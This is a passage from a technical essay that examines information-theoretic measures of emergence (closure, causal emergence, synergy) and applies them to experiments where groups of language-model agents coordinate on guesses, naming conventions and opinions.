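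The example matters for the first alternative explanation above, that one member does the whole computation, because a level can be computationally closed even when a member it leaves out decides everything that happens there. Informational closure rules this out, but only relative to the micro-state the investigator recorded. Rosas and colleagues say that causal states are guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions only if the system is fully observed. If the investigator leaves out something that affects all the agents, such as a shared prompt, the causal states are only the best available predictors.

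Closure is simple to test for Markov processes, whose next state depends only on the present one. The micro-process is *strongly lumpable* if the macro-states also form a Markov process, with the same probabilities whatever the starting conditions. The count of 1s meets this condition when any agent can copy any other. The theorem that derives informational closure from strong lumpability also requires the process to keep moving among all its states, but the four agents eventually stop at all 0s or all 1s. If the chosen agent occasionally picks 0 or 1 at random instead of copying, the agents never stop for good, and the count is closed in all three senses.

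### Levels within levels

Closed levels are rare. Four agents with two states each have 16 micro-states, which can be grouped in more than ten billion ways. Rosas and colleagues note that most coarse-grainings of a Markov process do not produce another Markov process.

Closed levels can be nested. For the copying agents, the number of agents holding the less common state is a closed level coarser than the count. When only one agent differs from the rest, the chance of reaching consensus in the next step is 1/4, whether that agent holds 0 or 1. This level can be used to predict when the agents will agree, but not which state they will agree on. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker who moves at random through a network of tightly linked communities. The walker's current community forms a closed level, and so does the size of that community.

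Rosas and colleagues prove that the closed levels of a system form a lattice, an ordering from the finest level to the coarsest. Some of these levels have the same ε-machine. For example, if a group consists of two exact copies of one process, each copy is a closed level, but both have the same ε-machine. Rosas and colleagues therefore prefer a second, usually simpler lattice made of the ε-machines, and propose using it to show which computations happen at which level.

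### Molecules in two chambers

One of their case studies is the Ehrenfest model, a standard model of diffusion. A container has two connected chambers and holds *n* molecules. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. The micro-state lists which chamber each molecule is in, and the macro-state *z* is the number in the left chamber. At each step, *z* falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*, and otherwise stays the same. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and *q* = 1/2, these probabilities are 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, so *z* drifts towards 20 on average.

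The probabilities depend on *z* but not on which molecules are where, so the process is strongly lumpable and the count is closed in all three senses. Rosas and colleagues conclude that controlling the future number of molecules on the left only requires setting the present number, that arranging individual molecules adds nothing, and that the number can be simulated without the molecules. The information that the present gives about the next step can also be divided into a part that belongs to the count and a remainder. With four molecules and *q* = 1/2, the full micro-state gives 2 bits of information about the next micro-state, while the count gives about 0.64 bits about the next count.

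The count of molecules in a chamber is closed even though the molecules never affect one another. Each switches chambers with probability *q*/*n* at every step, wherever the others are. So a count can be closed without the group doing anything together. A single molecule's position is also closed, while a single copying agent's state is not, so an investigator who finds a closed level should check whether the individual members are closed too.

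Closed levels are still useful. Rosas and colleagues describe models of refugees who move between locations. Under certain conditions, one can predict the number of people at each location without tracking individuals. The amount of computation the simulation needs then depends mostly on the number of locations and much less on the number of people.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a rival account in 2013, which Hoel (2025) summarises in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. Their test is whether causes and effects are more tightly linked at the macro-level than at the micro-level. Hoel's example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for this reading, but the exact arrangement of its particles was not, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

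The 2013 theory relies on a measure called effective information. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) defines it as the mutual information between a system's state and the state that follows, when interventions set the first to each possible state with equal probability. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. If effective information is higher at a macro-level than at the micro-level, the system shows causal emergence.

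Suppose two agents each hold 0 or 1. If both hold 1, they stay that way. Otherwise they move at random to 00, 01 or 10. An observer who sees 11 knows that the agents started there, but one who sees any other state cannot tell which of the other three they came from. If the four starting states are equally likely, the effective information is 0.81 bits. Grouping these micro-states into "both hold 1" and "not both" gives two macro-states, each of which always leads to itself. If the two macro-states are equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit, so by this measure the macro-level has the stronger causal structure.

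The main objection is that the extra 0.19 bits come from how often each intervention is made. Setting each micro-state equally often puts the agents in 11 a quarter of the time, while setting each macro-state equally often puts them there half the time. If we set "both hold 1" only a quarter of the time, the macro-level also gives 0.81 bits. In general, coarse-graining cannot increase mutual information if both levels use the same underlying distribution.

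The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this problem. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel concede that overall effective information shows no emergence under the observed distribution, but find that the other measures they tested do. Hoel also wrote a reply to Aaronson's post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, and Aaronson added to the post that he stood by what he had written.

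Hoel's 2016 paper defends the choice of distribution by comparing a system to a communication channel, which has a fixed capacity that different causal models use to different degrees. The two agents have a capacity of one bit, and setting each macro-state equally often reaches it. But interventions on micro-states can reach it too, for example by setting the agents to 11 half the time and to 00 the other half. The comparison gives a practical reason to intervene at the macro-level, but it doesn't show that the macro-level has causal powers that the micro-level lacks.

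### Hoel's revision

Hoel accepts in his 2025 paper that a theory of emergence should not depend on equal interventions. His new measure combines determinism, which is high when each state has few possible effects, with specificity, which is high when different states have different effects. With *n* states, causes *C* and effects *E*, the sum is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1 = [*H*(*E*) − *H*(*E*|*C*)] / log₂ *n*,

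where CP stands for "causal primitives", *H*(*E*) is the uncertainty about the effect, and *H*(*E*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the cause. Under equal interventions this is the old effective information divided by its largest possible value.

Dividing by the maximum possible information matters in a case that Hoel says the first theory missed. Eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads at random to any state in its own block. Effective information is one bit at both levels, so the old measure shows no gain from grouping the states into blocks. CP rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks, because eight states could carry three bits and two blocks could carry only one.

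Hoel still recommends equal interventions at each level. Without them, he argues, measuring how strongly a light switch affects a bulb would require weighting the switch's positions by their atoms. But he gives an example in which CP rises at a macro-level even though both levels use the observed distribution.

Such gains can only come from the smaller divisor, since the mutual information does not increase, and they do not always occur. For the four agents who can copy anyone, intervening equally on every state gives a CP of 0.53 for the 16 micro-states and 0.59 for the five counts, so the count appears to add something. Effective information falls from 2.10 bits to 1.38, so there is no emergence here by the first theory. But if we weight each count by the number of micro-states behind it (1, 4, 6, 4 and 1), the CP for the counts is only 0.39. Whether the count adds anything therefore still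 depends on the choice of interventions.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the revised theory to every possible coarse-graining of a small system. It defines a level's gain as the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP of any finer level that leads to it. One of the paper's example systems has five states: a source that the process leaves, two states that form a cycle, and two in which the process gets stuck. Only five of the system's 52 possible levels have any gain. The largest gain is at the level an observer would probably choose, which groups the states into source, cycle and end states. The method can thus pick out sensible levels, but it still uses equal interventions at every level.

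### Is a closed level enough for computation?

Hoel objects that closure only shows which macro-levels are valid descriptions of a system, not what they contribute. If each of the eight states in his example always led back to itself, the two blocks would still be closed, but grouping the states would add nothing to their CP.

Rosas and colleagues recognise a similar problem. A part of a system that is pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing predicts it better than its own history does. Under rule 60, in which each cell takes the parity of itself and one neighbour, the parity of the whole ring is even after every step. This level is also closed, because it has only one value. Rosas and colleagues call such levels computationally trivial, since their ε-machines have a single state.

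The parity of the ring under rule 150 passes this test because it can start odd or even and never changes. Rosas and colleagues count this storage of one bit as a computation. By that standard, a row of untouched switches also computes. Most computations involve storage, but saying that a group computes usually means that it transforms its inputs.

The copying agents do more than store a bit, and the count of 1s is closed throughout, but it is hard to find a useful function for what they compute. Each agent's starting state is equally likely to be the one the whole group ends up with. If three of the four agents start with 1, the group ends with all 1s three times in four and with all 0s otherwise. If its task were to find the majority, it would be wrong a quarter of the time from this start.

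Rosas and colleagues also give an example of a closed level that does something recognisable. A Hopfield network is a model of memory made of simple neurons that are either on or off. The strengths of their connections depend on the patterns the network is meant to store. If it stores few enough patterns and has little noise, the network tends to turn a damaged version of a pattern into the complete one. The closed level is a list of how closely the neurons' present activity matches each stored pattern. The function is roughly to recover the stored pattern from a damaged copy, and one can say what would count as an error. Because the level is closed, the recovery works through these similarities, whichever neurons produce them.

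A group can also compute something even when the obvious macro-level is not closed. The GKL rule finds the majority on most starts, but two starts with the same number of 1s can end in opposite states, so the count's future cannot be predicted from the count alone. Causal emergence is not necessary for computation either. Wolpert and Korbel describe Fredkin and Toffoli's model of a computer made of colliding billiard balls, which can carry out any logical circuit and is fully reversible. In a finite version where every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, CP is already 1 at the micro-level, so no coarser level could increase it.

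Closure therefore helps to establish the level at which a group's method works, but identifying the function the group computes requires separate evidence from inputs, outputs and errors. Closure is also hard to use this way outside simulations. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to large systems is estimating ε-machines from data, because the machines can be very large.

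## Can joint information processing be measured from records of behaviour?

Researchers who have only a record of what each agent did at each step often try to measure how much information about the group's future is available from the agents together but not from any single agent. This quantity is simpler than an ε-machine, and measuring it requires no intervention in the group, but it does not show what produced the pattern in the record.

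### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. It is *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *H* is uncertainty, as before.

Suppose two agents each hold an independent fair random bit, and a third announces their parity. Someone who sees only the first agent's bit has even odds of guessing the announcement, so that bit alone gives 0 bits of information about it. The same is true of the second agent's bit, but the two together give 1 bit. If instead both agents hold copies of the same random bit and the third announces it, either copy gives 1 bit of information, and seeing the other adds nothing.

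Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a general way to separate such cases, now called partial information decomposition. It divides what two agents reveal about a target into four parts: information that only the first has, information that only the second has, redundant information that each has, and synergistic information that is available only from both together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

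- *I*(*X*₁;*Y*) = redundant + unique to 1
- *I*(*X*₂;*Y*) = redundant + unique to 2
- *I*(*X*₁,*X*₂;*Y*) = redundant + unique to 1 + unique to 2 + synergistic

If no part may be negative, these equations imply that the parity example is pure synergy and the copied bit is pure redundancy. But in most cases three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so one also needs a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it by taking the smaller amount of information that either agent gives about each value of the target, then averaging these amounts. A simpler definition, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of *I*(*X*₁;*Y*) and *I*(*X*₂;*Y*).

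Both definitions can give strange results. Suppose two agents who never interact each hold an independent random bit forever, and the target is the pair of bits they will hold next. Each agent alone reveals 1 bit about the target, and together they reveal 2, so one would expect 1 unique bit from each and no synergy. But both definitions depend only on how much each agent reveals, not on whether they reveal the same thing, so 1 bit counts as redundant. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy, and proposed a geometric alternative.

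### The whole minus the parts

The number of parts grows very quickly, from 4 with two agents to 18 with three and 166 with four, and with six it is in the millions. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, therefore proposed a shortcut that needs no definition of redundancy. An investigator chooses a macro-state *V*, such as the majority choice, and calculates

Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ;*V*ₜ′) − Σⱼ *I*(*X*ʲₜ;*V*ₜ′),

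where *X*ʲₜ is the state of agent *j* at time *t*, and *t*′ is a later time. The first term is how well the macro-state predicts its own future. The second adds up how well each agent, taken alone, predicts that same future. If the difference is positive, the macro-state is "causally emergent" in their sense: it carries information about the future that no single agent has. They call this the practical criterion.

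For example, three voters each choose A or B by a fair coin toss, and at every step all three adopt the majority choice. The initial majority predicts the next majority perfectly, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. A single vote agrees with the majority three times in four, so it gives about 0.19 bits. The score is 1 − 3 × 0.19, or about +0.43. After one step the voters all agree, so each vote gives the full bit and the score falls to 1 − 3 = −2.

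The rule has not changed, and the voters have just found the majority. A low score therefore does not rule out computation, because the computation may already be over. An investigator who recorded many such votes for ten steps each and pooled the steps would get a score of about −1.5, because nine steps in ten come after consensus.

The score can go so far below zero because it subtracts the same shared bit three times. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the repeated information back in stages. This requires a definition of redundancy after all, and they use minimum mutual information in their tests. With that choice, the voters' score becomes 0.81 before the first step and 0 afterwards. The corrected score still depends on the time of measurement, as it should, because after consensus one vote is enough to know all the others.

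The same effect appeared in 2020 when Rosas and colleagues applied the practical criterion to a simulated flock of ten birds, using the flock's centre as the macro-state. The score was positive only when the birds had a moderate tendency to avoid one another. When the tendency was strong, no lasting flock formed and the centre was hard to predict. When there was no such tendency, the birds circled a slowly moving centre, and each bird provided so much information about the centre's future position that the sum across birds exceeded the information provided by the centre's current position. Rosas and colleagues treat such negative scores as inconclusive.

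A positive score does not show that the agents interact, because the criterion measures only prediction. Three voters who toss their coins and then keep their choices forever, without communicating, also score +0.43 because their majority persists. The parity of a ring of cells under rule 150 never changes, and it scores a full bit from random starts even when every link between the cells is cut.

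A companion measure in the 2020 paper, which concerns the future of one agent instead of the macro-state, does distinguish the two groups of voters. Where everyone adopts the majority choice, the current majority gives 1 bit about any voter's next choice and the three votes taken separately give a total of 0.57 bits, so the difference is again +0.43. Where everyone keeps their own choice, the majority gives 0.19 bits about a voter's next choice, but that voter's current choice gives 1 bit, so the difference is −0.81.

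### Ten agents and a hidden number

The most detailed attempt to apply these measures to language models is Christoph Riedl's experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. In each round, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They exchange no messages, cannot see one another's guesses and do not know the size of the group.

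If all ten agents respond to the feedback in the same way, they usually get stuck. With a target of 84, ten guesses of 8 make 80 and ten guesses of 9 make 90. To reach 84, six agents must guess 8 while four guess 9, but nobody tells them who should guess which number. Human groups can solve the task reliably by settling into different roles.

Riedl chose the task, and the prompt includes a recommended method, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. Any undesigned part of the computation would be how the agents come to differ. The program that runs the game also does part of the computation by adding up the guesses and comparing the total with the target.

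After 7,150 trial games with groups of 3 to 15, Riedl ran the main experiment with GPT-4.1. He compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends the midpoint method.
- The persona prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt adds to the persona an instruction to think about what other agents might guess and to complement them.

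For the information measures, he used each agent's distance from an equal share of the target and took the group's total error as the macro-state. Because the records are short, he reduced every quantity to two values, high or low.

He applied the practical criterion and two other tests. One, which he calls emergence capacity, uses Williams and Beer's definition to measure the synergy in what each pair of agents' current guesses reveals about the pair's next guesses. The group's result is the median over all pairs. The other measures how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and how much of that the most informative pair among them does not reveal.

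Short records make mutual information look larger than it is, so each result needs a baseline. Riedl cut each group's record into short blocks of time and rearranged them at random 200 times, moving all ten agents' guesses together. This keeps guesses from the same round together but destroys most of the order in time. He also swapped guesses between agents within a round, which keeps each round's total but removes any stable roles. The corrected score is the real score minus the median score of the shuffled records.

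### What the tests found

On the practical criterion, the corrected scores were typically above zero under all three prompts, and most clearly so under the plain one. The other tests gave a different order:

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion: *p*-value for scores above zero | 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.02 |
| Groups that pass the pair test at 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
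| Three agents' information about the next error: *p*-value for values above zero | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

Riedl concludes that theory-of-mind prompts turn a loose collection of agents into a stable, coordinated group. The last row supports this, as does a separate statistical model, in which this prompt produced the most lasting differences between agents. But a third agent added almost no information beyond that from the best pair, and Riedl attributes the stability to alignment between pairs rather than to more complex synergy. The evidence of synergy in the first two rows is weakest for the prompt that he thinks produces the best coordination. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

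The pair test is also hard to interpret because agents can pass it without coordinating. Two agents who ignore each other and each tend to stay where they are would show synergy by Williams and Beer's definition, like the pair who kept their bits, and rearranging the record in time would remove that synergy. Riedl partly addresses this by subtracting steady trends and, in another check, the behaviour of simulated agents that follow the midpoint method mechanically.

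The results depend heavily on which of these two baselines is used. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted trends, the pair test found synergy under the plain and persona prompts but not under the theory of mind prompt (*p* = 0.991). When he subtracted the simulated agents instead, the test found synergy only under the theory of mind prompt (*p* = 0.025). Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and closer to what he wants to measure. That is reasonable, but the finding is not yet secure because it reverses when the baseline changes.

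As a further check, he repeated the pair test with minimum mutual information as the definition of redundancy, and describes this as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. For two agents the opposite is true. The three equations imply that

synergistic = *I*(*X*₁,*X*₂;*Y*) − *I*(*X*₁;*Y*) − *I*(*X*₂;*Y*) + redundant,

so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. The share of groups that passed did fall, from 32 to 20 per cent, but he also changed the correction for short records in this check.

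To find out whether synergy helps, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23 per cent of groups had already finished by then, so he weighted the rest to adjust for their absence. Neither quantity predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, *p* = 0.014), so groups did better when they had both. This fits the game, in which agents must respond differently to the same feedback. The result is only a correlation, because Riedl randomised the prompts and not the synergy. He also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt affected success through synergy, but the effect fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

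He also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models:

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: theory of mind | Practical criterion, all groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | *p* = 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | *p* = 0.015 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | *p* = 0.0002 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | *p* = 0.66 |

Groups whose agents had personas succeeded more often in every model, but asking agents to think about the others reduced success in three of the four. Gemini's groups succeeded most often, but the pooled practical criterion detected no joint information processing in them. Their corrected scores were still above zero under two of the prompts. The pooled score evidently doesn't track how well a group does the task.

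Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, often got stuck after learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high. They reread the instructions again and again, looking for a whole number in between, instead of concluding that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### How a pooled test can succeed when single groups fail

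About 3.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups, or 21 out of 600, passed the practical criterion at the 0.05 level. If there were no effect, about 5 per cent, or 30 groups, should pass by chance. But when Riedl pooled the groups, the *p*-value was below 10<sup>−16</sup>.

These results are compatible because the pooled test uses every *p*-value, not just those below 0.05. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln *p* over all the groups and calculates how often chance alone would give so large a total. Suppose all 600 groups had a *p*-value of 0.25, meaning that a quarter of each group's shuffled records scored as high as the real one. No group would fall below 0.05, but chance should spread *p*-values evenly between 0 and 1, so 600 values of 0.25 would be very unlikely. Fisher's method gives them a pooled *p*-value of about 10<sup>−17</sup>.

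About 3.3 per cent of the Llama 3.1 8B groups passed, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but their pooled *p*-value was 1. Most of the groups that did not pass must have had high *p*-values, which means that shuffled records usually scored better than the real ones.

The pooled result for GPT-4.1 is evidence that the real records differ from their shuffled versions in at least one group. It doesn't show which groups differ or how many, so it can't establish synergy in any particular group. The median excess was also small, at 0.07 bits after Riedl removed trends.

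Pooling also magnifies any flaw the groups share. If the shuffling removes something besides joint information, such as an agent's habit of alternating between high and low guesses, each real record will score slightly better than its shuffled versions, and across 600 groups that slight advantage will make the pooled result highly significant. The simulated midpoint players are the best protection against this, and the median stayed above zero (0.11 bits) when Riedl subtracted their behaviour. When the pooled test was limited to the first ten rounds of each game, it was significant only for the theory-of-mind prompt (*p* = 0.028).

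This is fair evidence that the records of GPT-4.1 groups show, on average, slightly more joint structure than shuffled versions of the same records. Giving some groups feedback from another group's game would directly test whether the feedback produces this structure.

### Synergy as the criterion of emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Fernando Rosas, who helped to devise the practical criterion, proposed a general standard in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Under this standard, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

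One argument for information decomposition is that AI researchers use "synergy" for too many things. It can mean an interaction between parts of one network, a team's advantage over its members working independently, or the benefit of combining a person with a machine. Without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Information decomposition applies to any system with parts, and it supplies a quantity that could turn out to be zero, which makes a claim of synergy falsifiable. It also distinguishes agents who all carry the same information from agents who contribute different pieces, both of which people call "integration".

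The proposal has had some success inside single models. Riedl and Rosas report work by Urbina-Rodriguez and others, who measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components through which a language model combines information from different words. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers of trained models and absent in untrained ones, and disabling the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. This evidence is stronger than any from the guessing game because it includes the effect of disabling the parts thought to matter.

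Riedl and Rosas also argue that synergy requires differentiation, because cloned or synchronised parts can only repeat one another. That is true of parts that behave identically, but copies of one model can still have synergy. For example, two agents with the same weights can each hold a different bit, and the parity of the two bits can then be determined only from both agents.

They answer several objections themselves. One is that simpler measures would be enough. They reply that mutual information alone mixes up synergy and redundancy, and that their framework is meant to clarify what the simpler measures capture, not to replace them. Another objection is that networks, groups of agents and human-AI teams are different phenomena. They reply that the mechanisms differ but the way information is distributed may not, and that experiments will have to settle whether it does.

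The disagreement over redundancy is harder to resolve. Many researchers want an "identity axiom", which requires that when the target is just the pair of agents' states, the redundancy equals the mutual information between the agents. The axiom gives the expected answer for the two agents who keep their own bits. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no definition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's basic rules while keeping every part non-negative.

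Three agents are enough to show the conflict. The first two hold independent random bits, the third holds their parity, and the target is all three bits, which contain 2 bits of information in total. Any two of the agents are independent, so by the axiom no pair has redundant information. But each agent's bit follows from the other two together, so 1 bit is redundant between each agent and the remaining pair. That makes 3 bits out of a total of 2, so some other part must be negative.

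Definitions also disagree in simpler cases. If two agents hold random bits and the target is their logical AND, Williams and Beer's definition gives 0.5 bits of synergy. A definition based on what one can disclose without revealing either agent's bit, which Riedl and Rosas explain in an appendix, gives 0.31. They accept that no definition is best for every purpose, and recommend reporting results under at least two. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) sets out which desirable properties can and cannot hold together, so researchers can choose a definition knowing its trade-offs. The choice matters little where definitions agree that synergy is present, but it could decide the result for small effects like those in the guessing game.

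Testing only pairs causes a different kind of error. On a ring of ten cells under rule 150, each cell's next state is the parity of three cells. From a random start, the states of any two cells give no information about those two cells' next states, so the pair test gives zero for every pair, even though three cells together determine each next state exactly. Riedl acknowledges that his test must miss this kind of synergy. Testing all triples would help here, but it needs more data and would still miss a parity of four cells.

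The practical criterion avoids this limit, but its result depends on which macro-state the researcher chooses. The three voters who never change their minds score +0.43 if the macro-state is the majority, +1 if it is the parity of their votes, and 0 if it is the first voter's choice. Riedl and Rosas say that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy, and that researchers should justify each choice and try alternatives. They also mention that researchers can train a network to find a macro-state with a high score. This is useful for exploration, but the macro-state it finds needs testing on fresh records, for the same reason that a flexible decoder does.

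Even a perfect measure of synergy would not identify a function. Suppose that the three voters all adopt the minority choice when they disagree and all switch to the other option when they agree. The first majority still determines the next one, which is always its opposite, so the score at the first step is again +0.43. Mutual information does not change when the outcomes are relabelled, so it cannot distinguish a group that always finds the majority from one that always gets it wrong. To tell them apart, one must specify the right output for each input.

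## What do language models compute when they only react to one another?

In several other experiments, agents running language models see little except one another's choices, unlike the agents in Riedl's guessing game, who never saw one another's guesses. The groups often settle on a single option, even though no option is correct and nobody tells them to agree. A group may have identified the option that was most popular at the start, picked one by chance, or ended on an option that every copy of the model already favoured.

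### Pairs that learn to match

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a naming game. At each step, a program picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five games, with both players' letters and its score. The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a group.

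The researchers tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, every agent in a group ended up choosing the same letter. This also happened in groups of 200 agents. The researchers had specified that partners should match, but not that the whole group should.

These groups perform symmetry breaking, which means they settle on one of several equally good options. Any of the ten letters would be a correct result. The groups don't compute an initial majority, because the agents start with empty memories and no majority exists yet. The claim that the groups can break symmetry has good counterfactual support, since they also reached consensus with differently worded prompts and with random strings in place of letters.

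Whether agents need to interact to agree depends on the list of letters. With the ten letters of the main experiment, agents that had not yet played spread their choices widely, so they needed to play the games to reach agreement. But when the list was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had seen anyone else's choice. The group then settled on A, but this agreement comes from the agents' shared weights and is little evidence about the effect of interaction.

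### Where the bias comes from

Some letters won more often than others, although the program shuffled the list for each agent at every turn. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M and tracked the first few choices of Llama 3.1 agents. In 10,000 trials, agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with an even chance. An agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch. The agents treated both letters alike up to this point.

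The difference appeared in the third game. Suppose an agent played M while its partner played Q, then switched to Q and met a partner who played M. The agent switches back to M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it switches back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the share choosing M rises to 56 per cent. More pairs then match on M, and matching makes agents keep their letter, so M's lead grows.

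The paper describes this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only when they have no history. Someone could give a single agent an invented record of two mismatches and observe the same preference for M. The bias is therefore already in how each agent responds to a history, and the interaction produces the histories that reveal it. A test that asks a single agent for one choice with no history would miss it.

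The researchers also tested how firmly a convention holds. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2, compared with about 25 per cent in an earlier experiment with people. Groups that started on the letter that usually wins took more committed agents to convert than groups that started on the weaker letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

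A group that can hold either letter stores one bit about its past. The Llama 3.1 groups cannot store this bit because they end on the same letter from both starting conditions.

### Larger groups, fewer surprises

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to much larger groups. Calling a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they measured in advance how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of up to five games, there are 1,365 histories. The simulated agents chose words according to these probabilities, and the results agreed closely with runs that used live models.

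The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Some groups of 24 strengthened a preference that agents had before playing, others developed a preference that the agents had lacked, and a few reversed the agents' preference. For example, Llama 3.1 agents favour "straight" over "gay" before playing, but groups of six or more come to favour "gay".

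Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents start out neutral between "White" and "African", but the chance that the group settles on "African" rises with its size:

| Number of agents | Runs that end on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the way the model responds to histories decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one pair of words to about 10,000 for another.

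The agents' initial preference doesn't determine which word a group settles on. Agents running all four models have nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settle on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settle on "his". The results therefore don't support describing the function of these groups in general as amplifying a bias. A bias is also part of the rule the agents follow, not an input to it. For a given model and pair of words, a large group that starts with empty memories always gives the same result, so the result carries no information about what happened in that run.

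The input can vary if the agents start with memories. Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation for *x*ₖ, the share of agents that have history *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after playing an agent with history *j*. The first term counts agents that leave history *k* when they play, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. For some models and word pairs, consensus on either word is stable, so a large group can end on either, depending on the memories it starts with. For others, only one consensus is stable. With Llama agents and the words "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, and large groups stay mixed.

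The equation also shows that the numbers of agents with each of the 1,365 histories form a closed description of the group. Because partners meet at random and all agents follow the same table, these numbers are all we need to know about the agents to calculate the next step. The share of agents that last used each word is not enough, because agents with the same last word respond differently if their earlier games differed. Curves of each word's popularity make the results easy to read, but they leave out most of what determines the next step.

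### Agents that see everyone's choice

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which each agent holds one of two opinions, labelled with letters such as k and z. At each step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all its "friends" and their opinions, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. The agent has no memory, and the list does not include its own current opinion. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.

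The program also swaps the two opinions' labels at random between steps, so a tendency to answer k helps one opinion as often as the other. This is a good control for the agents' common weights, because a shared bias toward one letter can't produce agreement on an opinion.

With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full consensus in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion for each possible division of the group. They write *m* for the number who hold the first opinion minus the number who hold the second, divided by the size of the group. For most models, the probability of choosing the first opinion is close to

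*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β is called the "majority force". If β is 0, agents choose by a coin toss. If β is 2, an agent that sees a majority of 70 to 30 joins it 83 per cent of the time.

The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as most of the others and heat disturbs this alignment. A high β corresponds to a low temperature. The Curie-Weiss model predicts that a group leans to one side once β exceeds 1, but quickly reaches full consensus only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. This threshold rises slowly with group size, while the measured β falls for most language models as the list gets longer. The two are equal at a language model's critical size, beyond which the time to reach consensus grows exponentially.

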